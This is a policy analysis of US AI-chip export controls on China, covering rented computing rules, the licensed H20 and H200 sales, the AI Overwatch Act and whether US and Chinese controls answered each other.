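A Shanghai company could rent 5,000 B200s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence, although their aggregate TPP of 180 million is 15 times the threshold. BIS restricts exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, and these chips have never left the United States. The same American operator would need a licence to supply the same customer from Frankfurt. ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this gap and wonders whether Chinese laboratories will rent in Virginia in the meantime. That would be risky, because the American government can put direct pressure on an operator at home and could learn far more about the laboratories' work there than in Johor. The customer-identification proposal of 2024 would have applied to this case.

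Suppose that the company instead rents 500 H100s from each of two unconnected operators in Japan. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP. The total of 15.8 million is over the threshold, but the sites are not linked, so section 744.24 does not apply to either. It might apply if the customer ran one training job across both, since a digital link is enough, and the customer could possibly do this without either operator knowing. Splitting works better for answering users' requests, because separate sites can handle separate users without exchanging data. It quickly gets harder at larger scale, because a company that wanted 10,000 H100s would need at least 14 unlinked sites, and every operator would have to keep its other covered customers' use very small.

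Chips for small sites can also need a licence. BIS now says that its 2023 control already applied where a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. A site with 600 H100s provides only 9.5 million TPP, well below the new threshold, but if one Chinese tenant rents all of it, the seller would have needed a licence on BIS's reading. The customer in Japan would therefore have to use no more than half of each site's computing power as well as stay below 12 million TPP.

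Suppose a Finnish operator buys 5,000 B200s for European customers and two years later leases 400 of them, with a combined 14.4 million TPP, to a Chinese company's subsidiary. BIS treats the change as a new "transfer (in-country)", its term for a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, so the operator must obtain a licence before the lease begins. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. A lease of 300 chips, with 10.8 million TPP, would not need a licence. The operator could also need a licence without signing a new contract, if a Chinese group bought one of its existing European tenants. It would therefore have to keep checking who owns its customers for as long as it has the chips.

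### Whether BIS has the authority

The dispute over BIS's authority is about whether it is regulating chips or a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, and for years BIS told companies that selling computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale points out that BIS lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a change in the law. Congress did not pass the bill, and BIS then did much of what the bill would have authorised.

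BIS can reply that the rule restricts shipping chips for a particular end use, as BIS has done for years, and does not formally regulate the service. Since 2022, for instance, exporters have needed licences for chips they know will go into Chinese supercomputers. This defence is fairly strong for new shipments. It is also reasonable when an operator changes how it uses its chips, because the regulations have long counted a change of end use as a transfer.

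It is much weaker for data centres that already served Chinese customers before the rule, because nothing has been shipped and the use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift in such a case. The phrase "future export restrictions" suggests that an operator without a licence would mainly risk being refused new chips. AnJie Broad thinks BIS might go further and treat continued service as an unauthorised change of use, with fines or a place on the Entity List. An operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips will probably comply either way.

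BIS's reinterpretation of its 2023 control is harder to defend. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS wrote that the phrase "for an entity" had never been limited to companies that received the chips, and also covered shipments made on a company's behalf, including those to a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user. It advised companies that had broken the requirement under this reading to report themselves. The word "for" is broader than "to", and a chip bought solely to serve one Chinese tenant is in some sense bought for it. But nobody reading the regulation in 2024 could have worked out a 50 percent test from that word, and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 supported the opposite reading. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review treats the reading as a retroactive ban.

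The reinterpretation puts operators in a difficult position even if BIS never brings a case. To obtain a licence by February, an operator must describe its Chinese tenants to BIS, which may regard the arrangement as a violation going back to 2023. Challenging BIS in court would also be hard, because Congress exempted actions under the 2018 act from the usual judicial review. A company might have to wait for a penalty and contest that. Businesses can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS may change it afterwards.

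### Megaspeed and the problem of intermediaries

Customer checks and country-specific licences both address the risk that Chinese firms will get computing capacity through intermediaries that look harmless. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company supplied by Nvidia, drew attention to this risk, and ChinaTalk cites the case as evidence that such access occurs. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and it once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia, enough for almost 50,000 H100s. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of the company.

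A rule based only on a buyer's registered address would have little effect on such an arrangement, whatever the investigation finds about Megaspeed. Under the November rule, a seller must check who owns and controls the operator's customers, and any chips sent to a Singapore-based company in Singapore or Malaysia need a licence regardless of who will use them. These checks still depend on documents from the operator, and an intermediary willing to conceal its real customer from Nvidia can also conceal it in a questionnaire. The licence requirement is therefore probably more useful than the ownership check, since it lets officials ask questions before the chips arrive.

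The case also affected the politics of the rule. BIS released it days after Jensen Huang, who had acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Critics had accused the Commerce Department of stalling action against diversion. A week later Nvidia's board reinstated Huang under pressure from Trump, and ChinaTalk now considers it uncertain whether the department will enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote for it. BIS has considerable room to be lenient without amending the rule, since it has published no criteria for approving licences under section 744.24 and will itself decide what counts as a recommender system.

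## Licensed chip sales and China's limits on buying

BIS also has wide discretion over chip sales to Chinese companies. Since mid-2025 it has licensed sales of some fairly powerful AI chips to China, subject to conditions, and the US government has taken a share of the proceeds. China also limits these sales, so a shipment needs permission from both governments. China's permission has been harder to get.

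### The return of the H20

When the US government began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, it told the company that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The government relented about three months later, during trade talks in which the H20 was a bargaining item. Nvidia announced in July that it would receive licences, and AMD expected the same for its MI308. In return, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

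The legal basis for this payment was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act does not let BIS charge for processing licence applications. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggested that Congress might examine whether the government had authority to take the money. It also reported former officials' concern that the government was negotiating national security decisions in exchange for revenue or trade concessions, which it had refused to do in the past.

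The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chip. At the end of July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited proposals by American lawmakers to build location tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "back door", but officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, so 15 percent of them would have been less than $8 million.

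### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, and AMD its MI325X, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for giving the government 25 percent. The H200 has almost seven times the processing power of the H20. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration argued the chips were generations behind the latest technology. Nvidia's two newer generations are Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

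The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into force on 15 January 2026 with its rule on case-by-case review. Blackwell chips exceed the rule's ceilings of 21,000 total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Exporters must also meet several conditions set out in the rule.

Under one condition, the total processing power of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers in that same product since its launch. A chip made only for China, as the H800 and H20 were, would have a limit of zero, so Nvidia cannot use this route to sell another such chip.

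The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from American customers. BIS does not name high-bandwidth memory, which has been scarcer than foundry capacity, and the ban on delays covers it only indirectly.

Before export, an independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of its links to other chips. The test would reveal a chip more powerful than its licence allows, but not how the buyer later uses it.

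The conditions also bar military users from the chips, even by remote access, and require the exporter to describe the physical security at the buyer's site. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba, which often publishes its models' weights, from doing so for a model it had trained on licensed H200s.

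The government collects the 25 percent payment as a tariff on imports, not under the licensing rule, although Business Today lists it among the rule's conditions. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first, where it pays the tariff. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). A tax on imports is on firmer legal ground than a share of export revenue, which probably explains why the chips are sent through the United States.

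### What BIS approved

The public learned how BIS had used its discretion on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released its licensing records. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. The largest approvals reported by Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, and by The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, went to internet companies:

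| Buyer | Chips approved | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Half from Nvidia, half from AMD |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 | Half from Nvidia, half from AMD |
| DiDi | 99,780 | 24,780 from Nvidia, 75,000 from AMD |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | From Nvidia; Alibaba had sought about 950,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Full request |
| BYD | 4,000 | Full request |

The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS limited how many chips each supplier could sell to each buyer. The approved chips would still provide more than half as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Alibaba's 75,000 H200s would have an aggregate TPP of nearly 1.2 billion, about 100 times the level above which BIS now requires a licence to supply a data centre that rents to Chinese customers.

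More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the exemption for recommender systems, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India. The timing of the listings weakens his criticism somewhat. About 17 percent of the approved chips were for Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025, but the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, soon withdrew them, and formally relisted them only in June, after the approvals. The list does not itself prohibit exports, and the January rule uses separate definitions of military users.

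BIS also had to approve the companies that would assemble the chips into servers. The New York Times counted about two dozen approved Chinese buyers and assemblers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of the Chinese military.

### What China let in

Even with a licence, an exporter needs a firm order, the chips must be tested in a laboratory and pass through American customs, and the Chinese authorities must then admit them. The approved orders Mathur lists are all marked "not shipped" in the committee's records. Reuters reported in May 2026 that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

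China has published no counterpart to the American rule, so outsiders know its policy mainly through press reports. By January 2026, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Beijing later made exceptions, and several major internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. At the same time, around 600,000 more were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

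In less than two weeks, ten thousand H200s could supply the computing time that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model. That many chips are enough to train a good model but far too few to serve hundreds of millions of users. The exceptions would therefore fit a policy of admitting some American chips for training, which Chinese chips do worst, and reserving the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers, though Beijing has not said this is its policy.

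Reuters attributes the limits to Beijing's wish to reduce its dependence on American technology, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says Beijing is encouraging companies to use domestic processors. Huawei benefits most. Orders that Alibaba places with Nvidia do not go to Huawei or Cambricon, and Chinese chipmakers need steady orders to justify new factories and improve their software.

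The security argument used against the H20 would also apply to the H200. Every licensed shipment passes through the United States for testing, which could give Chinese officials another reason to worry about tampering. American legislation may add to their suspicion. Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act, which Congress is close to passing, would direct the Commerce Department to require location trackers or similar monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia had already announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can report where its processors are. These measures are meant to stop smuggling, but they also support the Chinese regulator's 2025 complaint.

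Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2 percent of its total revenue. According to Financial Express, the figure covers all licensed products of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and Nvidia gave no breakdown. Several outlets describe it as H200 revenue. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, while the 600,000 reported to be in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those 600,000 as sold, or the reported number is too high.

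On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast included none. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia was under pressure in Washington because Huang had resigned five days earlier, and on the same day it announced a board committee to oversee export compliance. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Pressure in Washington and Beijing's limits probably both contributed. Beijing's limits explain why the business was small enough to give up, but not the timing, since Nvidia's sales to China had been growing.

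### The bet on dependence

The case for licensed sales is partly commercial. Trump said they would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The commercial gain has been modest so far, as a 25 percent tariff on the full $2.4 billion would have raised $600 million.

The strategic case for the sales is that they would keep China dependent on American technology. If Chinese developers could buy American chips, they would keep writing software for them, and Chinese chipmakers would lose the sales and experience they need to catch up. Washington, which controls the supply, could then threaten to cut China off. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Kessler made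 a milder version of the argument when BIS published the January rule, predicting that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang argued that leaving China would give an advantage to its domestic chipmakers, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia Stops H200 Chip Shipments to China After Jensen Huang's Exit*.

China's refusals are strong evidence against this bet, because the first step depends on Beijing's consent. Chinese companies plainly want the chips. They and their suppliers sought licences for 3.4 million, and when BIS restricted rented computing in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports. But the government has been willing to leave them short and is already turning most of the chips away, so a threat to withhold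 chips has limited force.

Washington had also given China good reason not to let its industry rely on permitted American chips. It stopped H20 sales overnight in April 2025, which showed Chinese officials that a permitted chip could become unavailable without warning.

The offer may have come too late, as defenders of the sales can argue, after three years of controls had pushed China towards its own chips. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance in technology and restricted foreign companies' access to the market as Chinese ones became more capable. Although more generous sales might have slowed Huawei for a time, they would probably not have changed the government's aim.

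Low sales do not settle the critics' concern that the chips will strengthen Chinese AI, because Beijing has kept sales low and could change its mind. If Huawei fell short of its production targets, Chinese officials could let in the chips waiting in Hong Kong, then block them again once domestic supply recovered. The licences would then cover China's shortages without making it dependent on US chips.

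### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has responded with a bill that would take some of these decisions away from the president. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's version of the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2 in January 2026 despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Senate version in April with bipartisan support.

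The April text of the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides chips into two classes. BIS would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip, meaning one with a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. Nvidia's Blackwell B200, with a TPP of 36,000, would be restricted under the first test. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19.4, meets neither test. The bill would also restrict any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceeds the older, much lower limits in entry 3A090, so Nvidia could not design a new chip for China with a TPP between 4,800 and 21,000.

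Under the bill, "covered" chips, the less powerful class, would still need individual licences. BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, and certify among other things that the sale would not reduce America's lead in total computing power or its supply of high-bandwidth memory. This class includes any data-centre chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, or with memory and link speeds that total at least 1,700 GB/s. The H20 is well above both figures. The government's notice to Nvidia in April 2025 did not include such a formula.

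The April text would also cancel every existing licence for covered chips and block new ones until the Commerce Department had sent Congress a strategy for the AI race. In that strategy, the department would have to determine whether China would "cease or reduce" its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. The administration adopted its licensing policy without publishing an answer.

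The proposed length of the ban on Blackwell-class chips has changed repeatedly. The House committee approved a ban of at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The April Senate text had no time limit. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes a July version with an 18-month ban, and Lau and colleagues report that a revised draft in November made the ban permanent. On 4 December, Eastland reported that the minimum was again 18 months in the version that congressional leaders had cleared for the annual defence bill. That version also restricts remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Some conservatives, including the former Republican congressman Tiahrt in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), want Congress to pass the defence bill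 without such additions.

An 18-month bar enacted in December 2026 would last until at least June 2028. It would change little at first, because the administration already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China and Trump has repeatedly supported keeping them out. It would mainly stop Trump from offering them to Xi in a later negotiation, as he offered the H200 after their 2025 meeting. When the bar expired, Blackwell would be more than four years old, about twice the H200's age when BIS began to license it, so it would be easier to argue for selling it as an outdated generation.

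## When one measure answers another

Trump could offer Xi the H200 because both governments had come to treat export controls as things they could exchange. Some controls were replies to the other side's previous measure, but others had been planned well before their supposed trigger, and China's most damaging controls came out of a dispute over tariffs. *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the controls of the Biden years as a tit-for-tat trade war, as do many other accounts. That phrase wrongly implies that each measure was a reply to the one before.

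### Tit for tat in a repeated game

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game theory problem in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both defect and get $1 each when they could have had $3 each. Axelrod gives the example of two industrial countries that keep trade barriers against each other although both would gain from removing them.

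Repeating the game can change the result. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play it many times, and the simplest one won. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. An opponent who defects once gains $2, by taking $5 instead of $3. Tit for Tat then defects in the next round, so an opponent who returns to cooperation gets nothing instead of $3. The expected loss is $3 times the chance of another round, so the opponent does better to cooperate if that chance is above two in three.

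The US-China exchange differs from this game. A defection in the game is the same act for both players, but nobody can calculate how much germanium is equivalent to one H100. The players are unequal, because in 2022 China could not replace the American chips it was losing, and any reply that hurt the United States as much would also have hurt China. Other countries, such as the Netherlands and Japan, take part too. And a ministry may spend a year preparing a control for its own reasons, then publish it when the other side's action gives it an occasion.

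A player using Tit for Tat retaliates, and then goes back to cooperating as soon as the other player does. Until the spring of 2025, the two governments answered restrictions with restrictions, but neither withdrew a major chip or mineral control in return for a concession on the other's controls.

### Four tests of a link

Four kinds of evidence help to separate replies from measures that would have come anyway.

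The first sign is timing. A control is more likely to be a reply if it appears a few days after the other side's. But officials can hardly write a detailed technical list in three days, so a very short gap usually means they had already prepared the measure and chose when to release it.

The stated reason for a measure is of limited use in judging whether it is retaliation, because both governments nearly always cite national security. Jeffrey Moon, a former American trade official quoted in South China Morning Post's *Normally bellicose China's meek response to US chip restrictions raises eyebrows*, said that when China retaliates it wants to cause proportionate pain, avoid harming itself and "claim deniability". An open admission of retaliation is therefore strong evidence that two measures are linked, but a denial is only weak evidence against it.

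Design is harder to disguise. A reply may name the country that provoked it, affect the same industry or copy the same legal device.

Finally, the two sides may later trade the measures away. If they remove two controls together, they evidently regard the controls as comparable. Joint removal is weaker evidence of why they introduced the controls, since a government can bargain with any control it has, whatever its original purpose.

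| First measure | Possible answer | Gap | Stated as a reply | Similar design | Traded away by November 2025 | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip and equipment rules, 7 October 2022 | WTO complaint, 12 December 2022 | 66 days | Yes | No | No | Certain, but only a protest |
| The same rules | Restriction on Micron, 21 May 2023 | 226 days | No | Partly | No | Probable |
| Dutch rule on lithography machines, 30 June 2023 | Gallium and germanium licensing, 3 July 2023 | 3 days | No | Partly | No | Probable |
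| US chip rule, 17 October 2023 | Graphite licensing, 20 October 2023 | 3 days | No | No | No | Weak |
| US equipment and memory package, 2 December 2024 | Ban on mineral sales to the US, 3 December 2024 | 1 day | Partly | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| US tariff of 10 percent, 4 February 2025 | Tungsten licensing, 4 February 2025 | Same day | No | No | No | Probable, to tariffs |
| US "reciprocal" tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Rare earth licensing, 4 April 2025 | 2 days | No | No | Partly | Strong, to tariffs |
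| Slow Chinese rare earth licensing, from April 2025 | US limits on chip-design software, late May 2025 | About 7 weeks | Yes | No | Yes | Strong |
| US Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Rare earth rules, 9 October 2025 | 10 days | Partly | Yes | Yes | Strong, though the answer went much further |

### October 2022 and the missing reply

The United States did not present its October 2022 rules as a reply to any Chinese export control. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified them by citing China's use of advanced chips for weapons, military decision-making and the surveillance of its own citizens. In a briefing reported by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), BIS also linked the rules to the broader aim of a speech by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, who wanted the United States to "maintain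 as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of using export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies", according to the website China-US Focus. RTHK's *China starts WTO action against US chip curbs* (2022) reported that the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, then complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), calling the complaint a "necessary way" to defend China's interests. This was the only Chinese measure before 2025 that was openly a reply to US controls. It was also harmless, since Washington does not accept that the WTO can judge its national security decisions. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, still lists it as pending.

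China's restraint surprised people who had watched it punish Australia and Lithuania for much smaller offences. The South China Morning Post offered several explanations, including the Communist Party congress that opened a week later and disagreement among Chinese officials and executives. The most convincing one is that China had little to threaten with. It usually retaliates by closing its market, but banning American chips would have deepened its own shortage. Banning rare earth exports would have hurt the United States, but China expected even tougher restrictions in return. It had also lost a WTO case over its earlier limits on rare earth exports.

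CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* explains the muted reaction differently. It says China had been responding since April 2018, when the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American chips. By 2022 China was already subsidising domestic chipmakers and stockpiling foreign equipment, so it had no new strategy to announce. The two explanations are compatible. China was reducing its dependence as fast as it could and had no quick way to punish the United States.

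A more material answer came in May 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China said that the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2023) and *China's response to the US tech war*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, both call this China's first retaliation. The regulator opened the review on 31 March, the day Japan announced its controls on chip-making equipment, so the allied controls may have done as much to trigger it as the American ones.

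Micron was a target China could restrict with little harm to itself. An analyst told AFP that South Korean and Chinese suppliers could completely replace Micron's consumer products (Weerasekara and Lin, 2023). Another said China was being careful because it could not quickly expand its own production to cover a shortfall.

### Gallium and graphite in 2023

Japan and the Netherlands said in March 2023 that they would restrict exports of chip-making equipment. Together with the United States, they made about 90 percent of the equipment used in chip factories, according to TIME. The Dutch government published its rule on 30 June, and three days later China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences.

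The spokesperson Shu Jueting denied any connection. At a press conference (MOFCOM, 2023), Shu said that the controls did not target any specific country and that China had told the United States and the European Union about them beforehand. If so, China had settled on the controls before 30 June. But the Dutch had announced their plans in March, so China still had plenty of time to prepare a reply.

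Other remarks at the same press conference suggest a link. Asked about possible new American limits on AI chips, Shu accused the United States of "abusing export control measures". Article 48 of China's Export Control Law uses almost the same words to describe what justifies countermeasures. Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told Shanghai Metals Market (2023) that China's controls were "just the beginning of China's countermeasures". Wei no longer spoke for the ministry, but he would have known how it worked.

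The design is only a partial match. Like the Netherlands, China required a licence without naming a country, and it chose materials that chipmakers use. But gallium has little to do with lithography or AI processors, and the licensing applied to every buyer. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted the timing but said the effect would depend on how officials handled licences. It seems best to call the measure a warning, since China showed that it could restrict a material without yet withholding it from anyone in particular.

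The link between the American chip rule of 17 October 2023 and China's graphite licensing three days later is much weaker. CSIS treats the licensing as a response, and the timing supports that. But graphite matters mainly for batteries, and CSIS's account of the damage is largely about electric vehicles. Earlier that month, the European Union had opened an investigation into subsidies for Chinese electric cars, which gave China another reason to show its power over battery materials. The American rule may have affected the timing of the licensing without causing it.

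The antimony licensing that China announced in August 2024 was more disruptive than some of China's supposed replies to American controls, even though it was not a response to any American chip measure of comparable size. China's shipments of antimony products fell 97 percent and prices tripled, according to CSIS.

### The ban of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chip-making equipment and three kinds of software, and placed 140 companies on the Entity List. The next day China banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States (Trivium China, *Beijing bans critical mineral exports to US*, 2024). It was the first time China had aimed a mineral control at the United States alone.

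The notice still gave national security and non-proliferation as the official reason, according to a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024). But China's Ministry of Commerce also accused Washington of weaponising trade and technology, and in November 2025 it suspended the ban as part of the truce. The evidence for a link is therefore strong on every test except the official reason.

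Even so, China's new regulation on dual-use exports took effect on 1 December, two days before the ban. MOFCOM may have been waiting for its new powers as well as for the American package. Both explanations could be true if officials had kept a list of possible countermeasures ready for the next American rule.

CSIS called the ban "largely symbolic" because China had shipped no unwrought gallium or germanium directly to the United States in the previous year. American buyers kept getting the metals through other countries, so China had responded quickly and clearly at almost no cost to either side.

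### Tariffs and rare earths

In 2025 the trigger changed to a new American tariff of 10 percent on Chinese goods, which Trump justified by China's role in the fentanyl trade. The day it took effect, 4 February, China introduced licences for tungsten and four other metals, along with tariffs on American coal and gas. The tungsten licences covered all destinations, and China has not given them up in any deal. The shared date is almost the only evidence that they were a response to the tariff.

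The link is much clearer in April. Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries on 2 April, including 34 percent on Chinese goods. Two days later China answered with its own 34 percent tariff and began to require licences for seven rare earths. MOFCOM again gave national security as its reason, but VOA and most other accounts connect the licences with the tariffs.

Of China's controls, this one came to matter most to chip factories because it covers yttrium, but it also affected many other industries. Treating all of China's measures as a reply to American chip controls therefore puts the most damaging one in the wrong dispute.

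The American licence requirement for the H20 came on 9 April, five days after the rare earth controls, but the evidence suggests that it was a separate chip policy rather than retaliation. Washington had been considering limits on the H20 for months. The stated reason, the risk of the chips being used in supercomputers, had nothing to do with minerals, and the requirement did not resemble any Chinese measure. It became part of the tariff dispute only afterwards.

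### Magnets for software

At talks in Geneva in May 2025, the two governments cut their tariffs for 90 days, and China agreed to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. China still required licences for rare earth exports, and magnet exports remained far below normal. Trump accused China of breaking the agreement. Late that month the United States told the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Cadence and Synopsys, that they needed licences to sell to China. It also held back parts for jet engines.

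In this case the United States was responding to China, and its officials said so. After negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington had imposed several measures while the rare earths "were not coming" and would now remove them. China approved more magnet exports, and in early July the United States lifted the software restrictions. For the first time, retaliation was followed by a return to cooperation on both sides, as in Tit for Tat.

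The H20 followed a few days later. Lutnick said the chip was part of the magnet deal, but he also hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which would have been a reason to sell it without any deal. Nvidia had been lobbying for the sales as well. The H20 control therefore meets the test of being traded away but fails the others. The chip's return shows how a control with its own purpose can later be used in bargaining.

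The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* describes China's success in 2025 as an important precedent, because China got Washington to lower tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions. It attributes this partly to China's refusal to buy American farm goods, so rare earths were not the only cause. But China had also used farm purchases as leverage in Trump's first term without such a result, whereas the rare earth threat to American car plants and military production was new.

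### The rules of October 2025

The last exchange before the truce began with the Affiliates Rule of 29 September, which extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later MOFCOM announced its own restrictions on half-owned subsidiaries, as well as the 0.1 percent rule on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths.

These two measures are the most similar in design of any pair. China copied the ownership test and the way BIS had singled out advanced chip factories in October 2022. BIS had required licences for supplies to Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers, and China's notice set limits of the same kind. Both governments suspended their rules after the Busan meeting, so the pair also passes the trading test.

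But the Affiliates Rule can explain only part of what China did that day. MOFCOM issued six notices on 9 October, covering further rare earths, processing technology, industrial diamonds and batteries. Officials could not have drafted all of these in ten days, and the battery controls have nothing to do with company ownership. The American rule probably explains the timing and one part of the controls, which China copied from it. The rest look like controls prepared in advance for a larger confrontation.

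The two governments described this sequence differently. MOFCOM complained that the United States had introduced a series of new restrictions within weeks of trade talks in Madrid, and singled out the Affiliates Rule. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, rejected the idea that China's rules were proportionate retaliation and called them an attempt to control global supply chains. Greer had a point about scale, since the Affiliates Rule reached subsidiaries of companies already on American lists, while the Chinese rule would have applied to manufacturers everywhere. MOFCOM's complaint about timing was also fair, because Washington had broadened its controls during a tariff truce.

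### Who started it

The American account begins with Chinese policy. In 2022, BIS pointed to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its use of computing for military modernisation. According to DIIS, some analysts see *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan published in 2015, as the trigger of the technology conflict. China had also used minerals for political pressure before any American chip controls. In 2010, after a collision near islands that both China and Japan claim, China threatened rare earth shipments to Japan.

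In the Chinese account, American export controls came first. MOFCOM said in 2023 that the United States had been suppressing China's chip industry "for some time" and splitting the global market. The strongest support for this view is the ZTE case of 2018. ZTE could not make its products without American chips and nearly went bankrupt. But the case also weakens the Chinese account, because ZTE had illegally sold equipment containing American technology to Iran, pleaded guilty, and then broken the terms of its settlement. Trump eventually let the company recover at Xi's personal request, which may have taught both leaders that export controls were negotiable.

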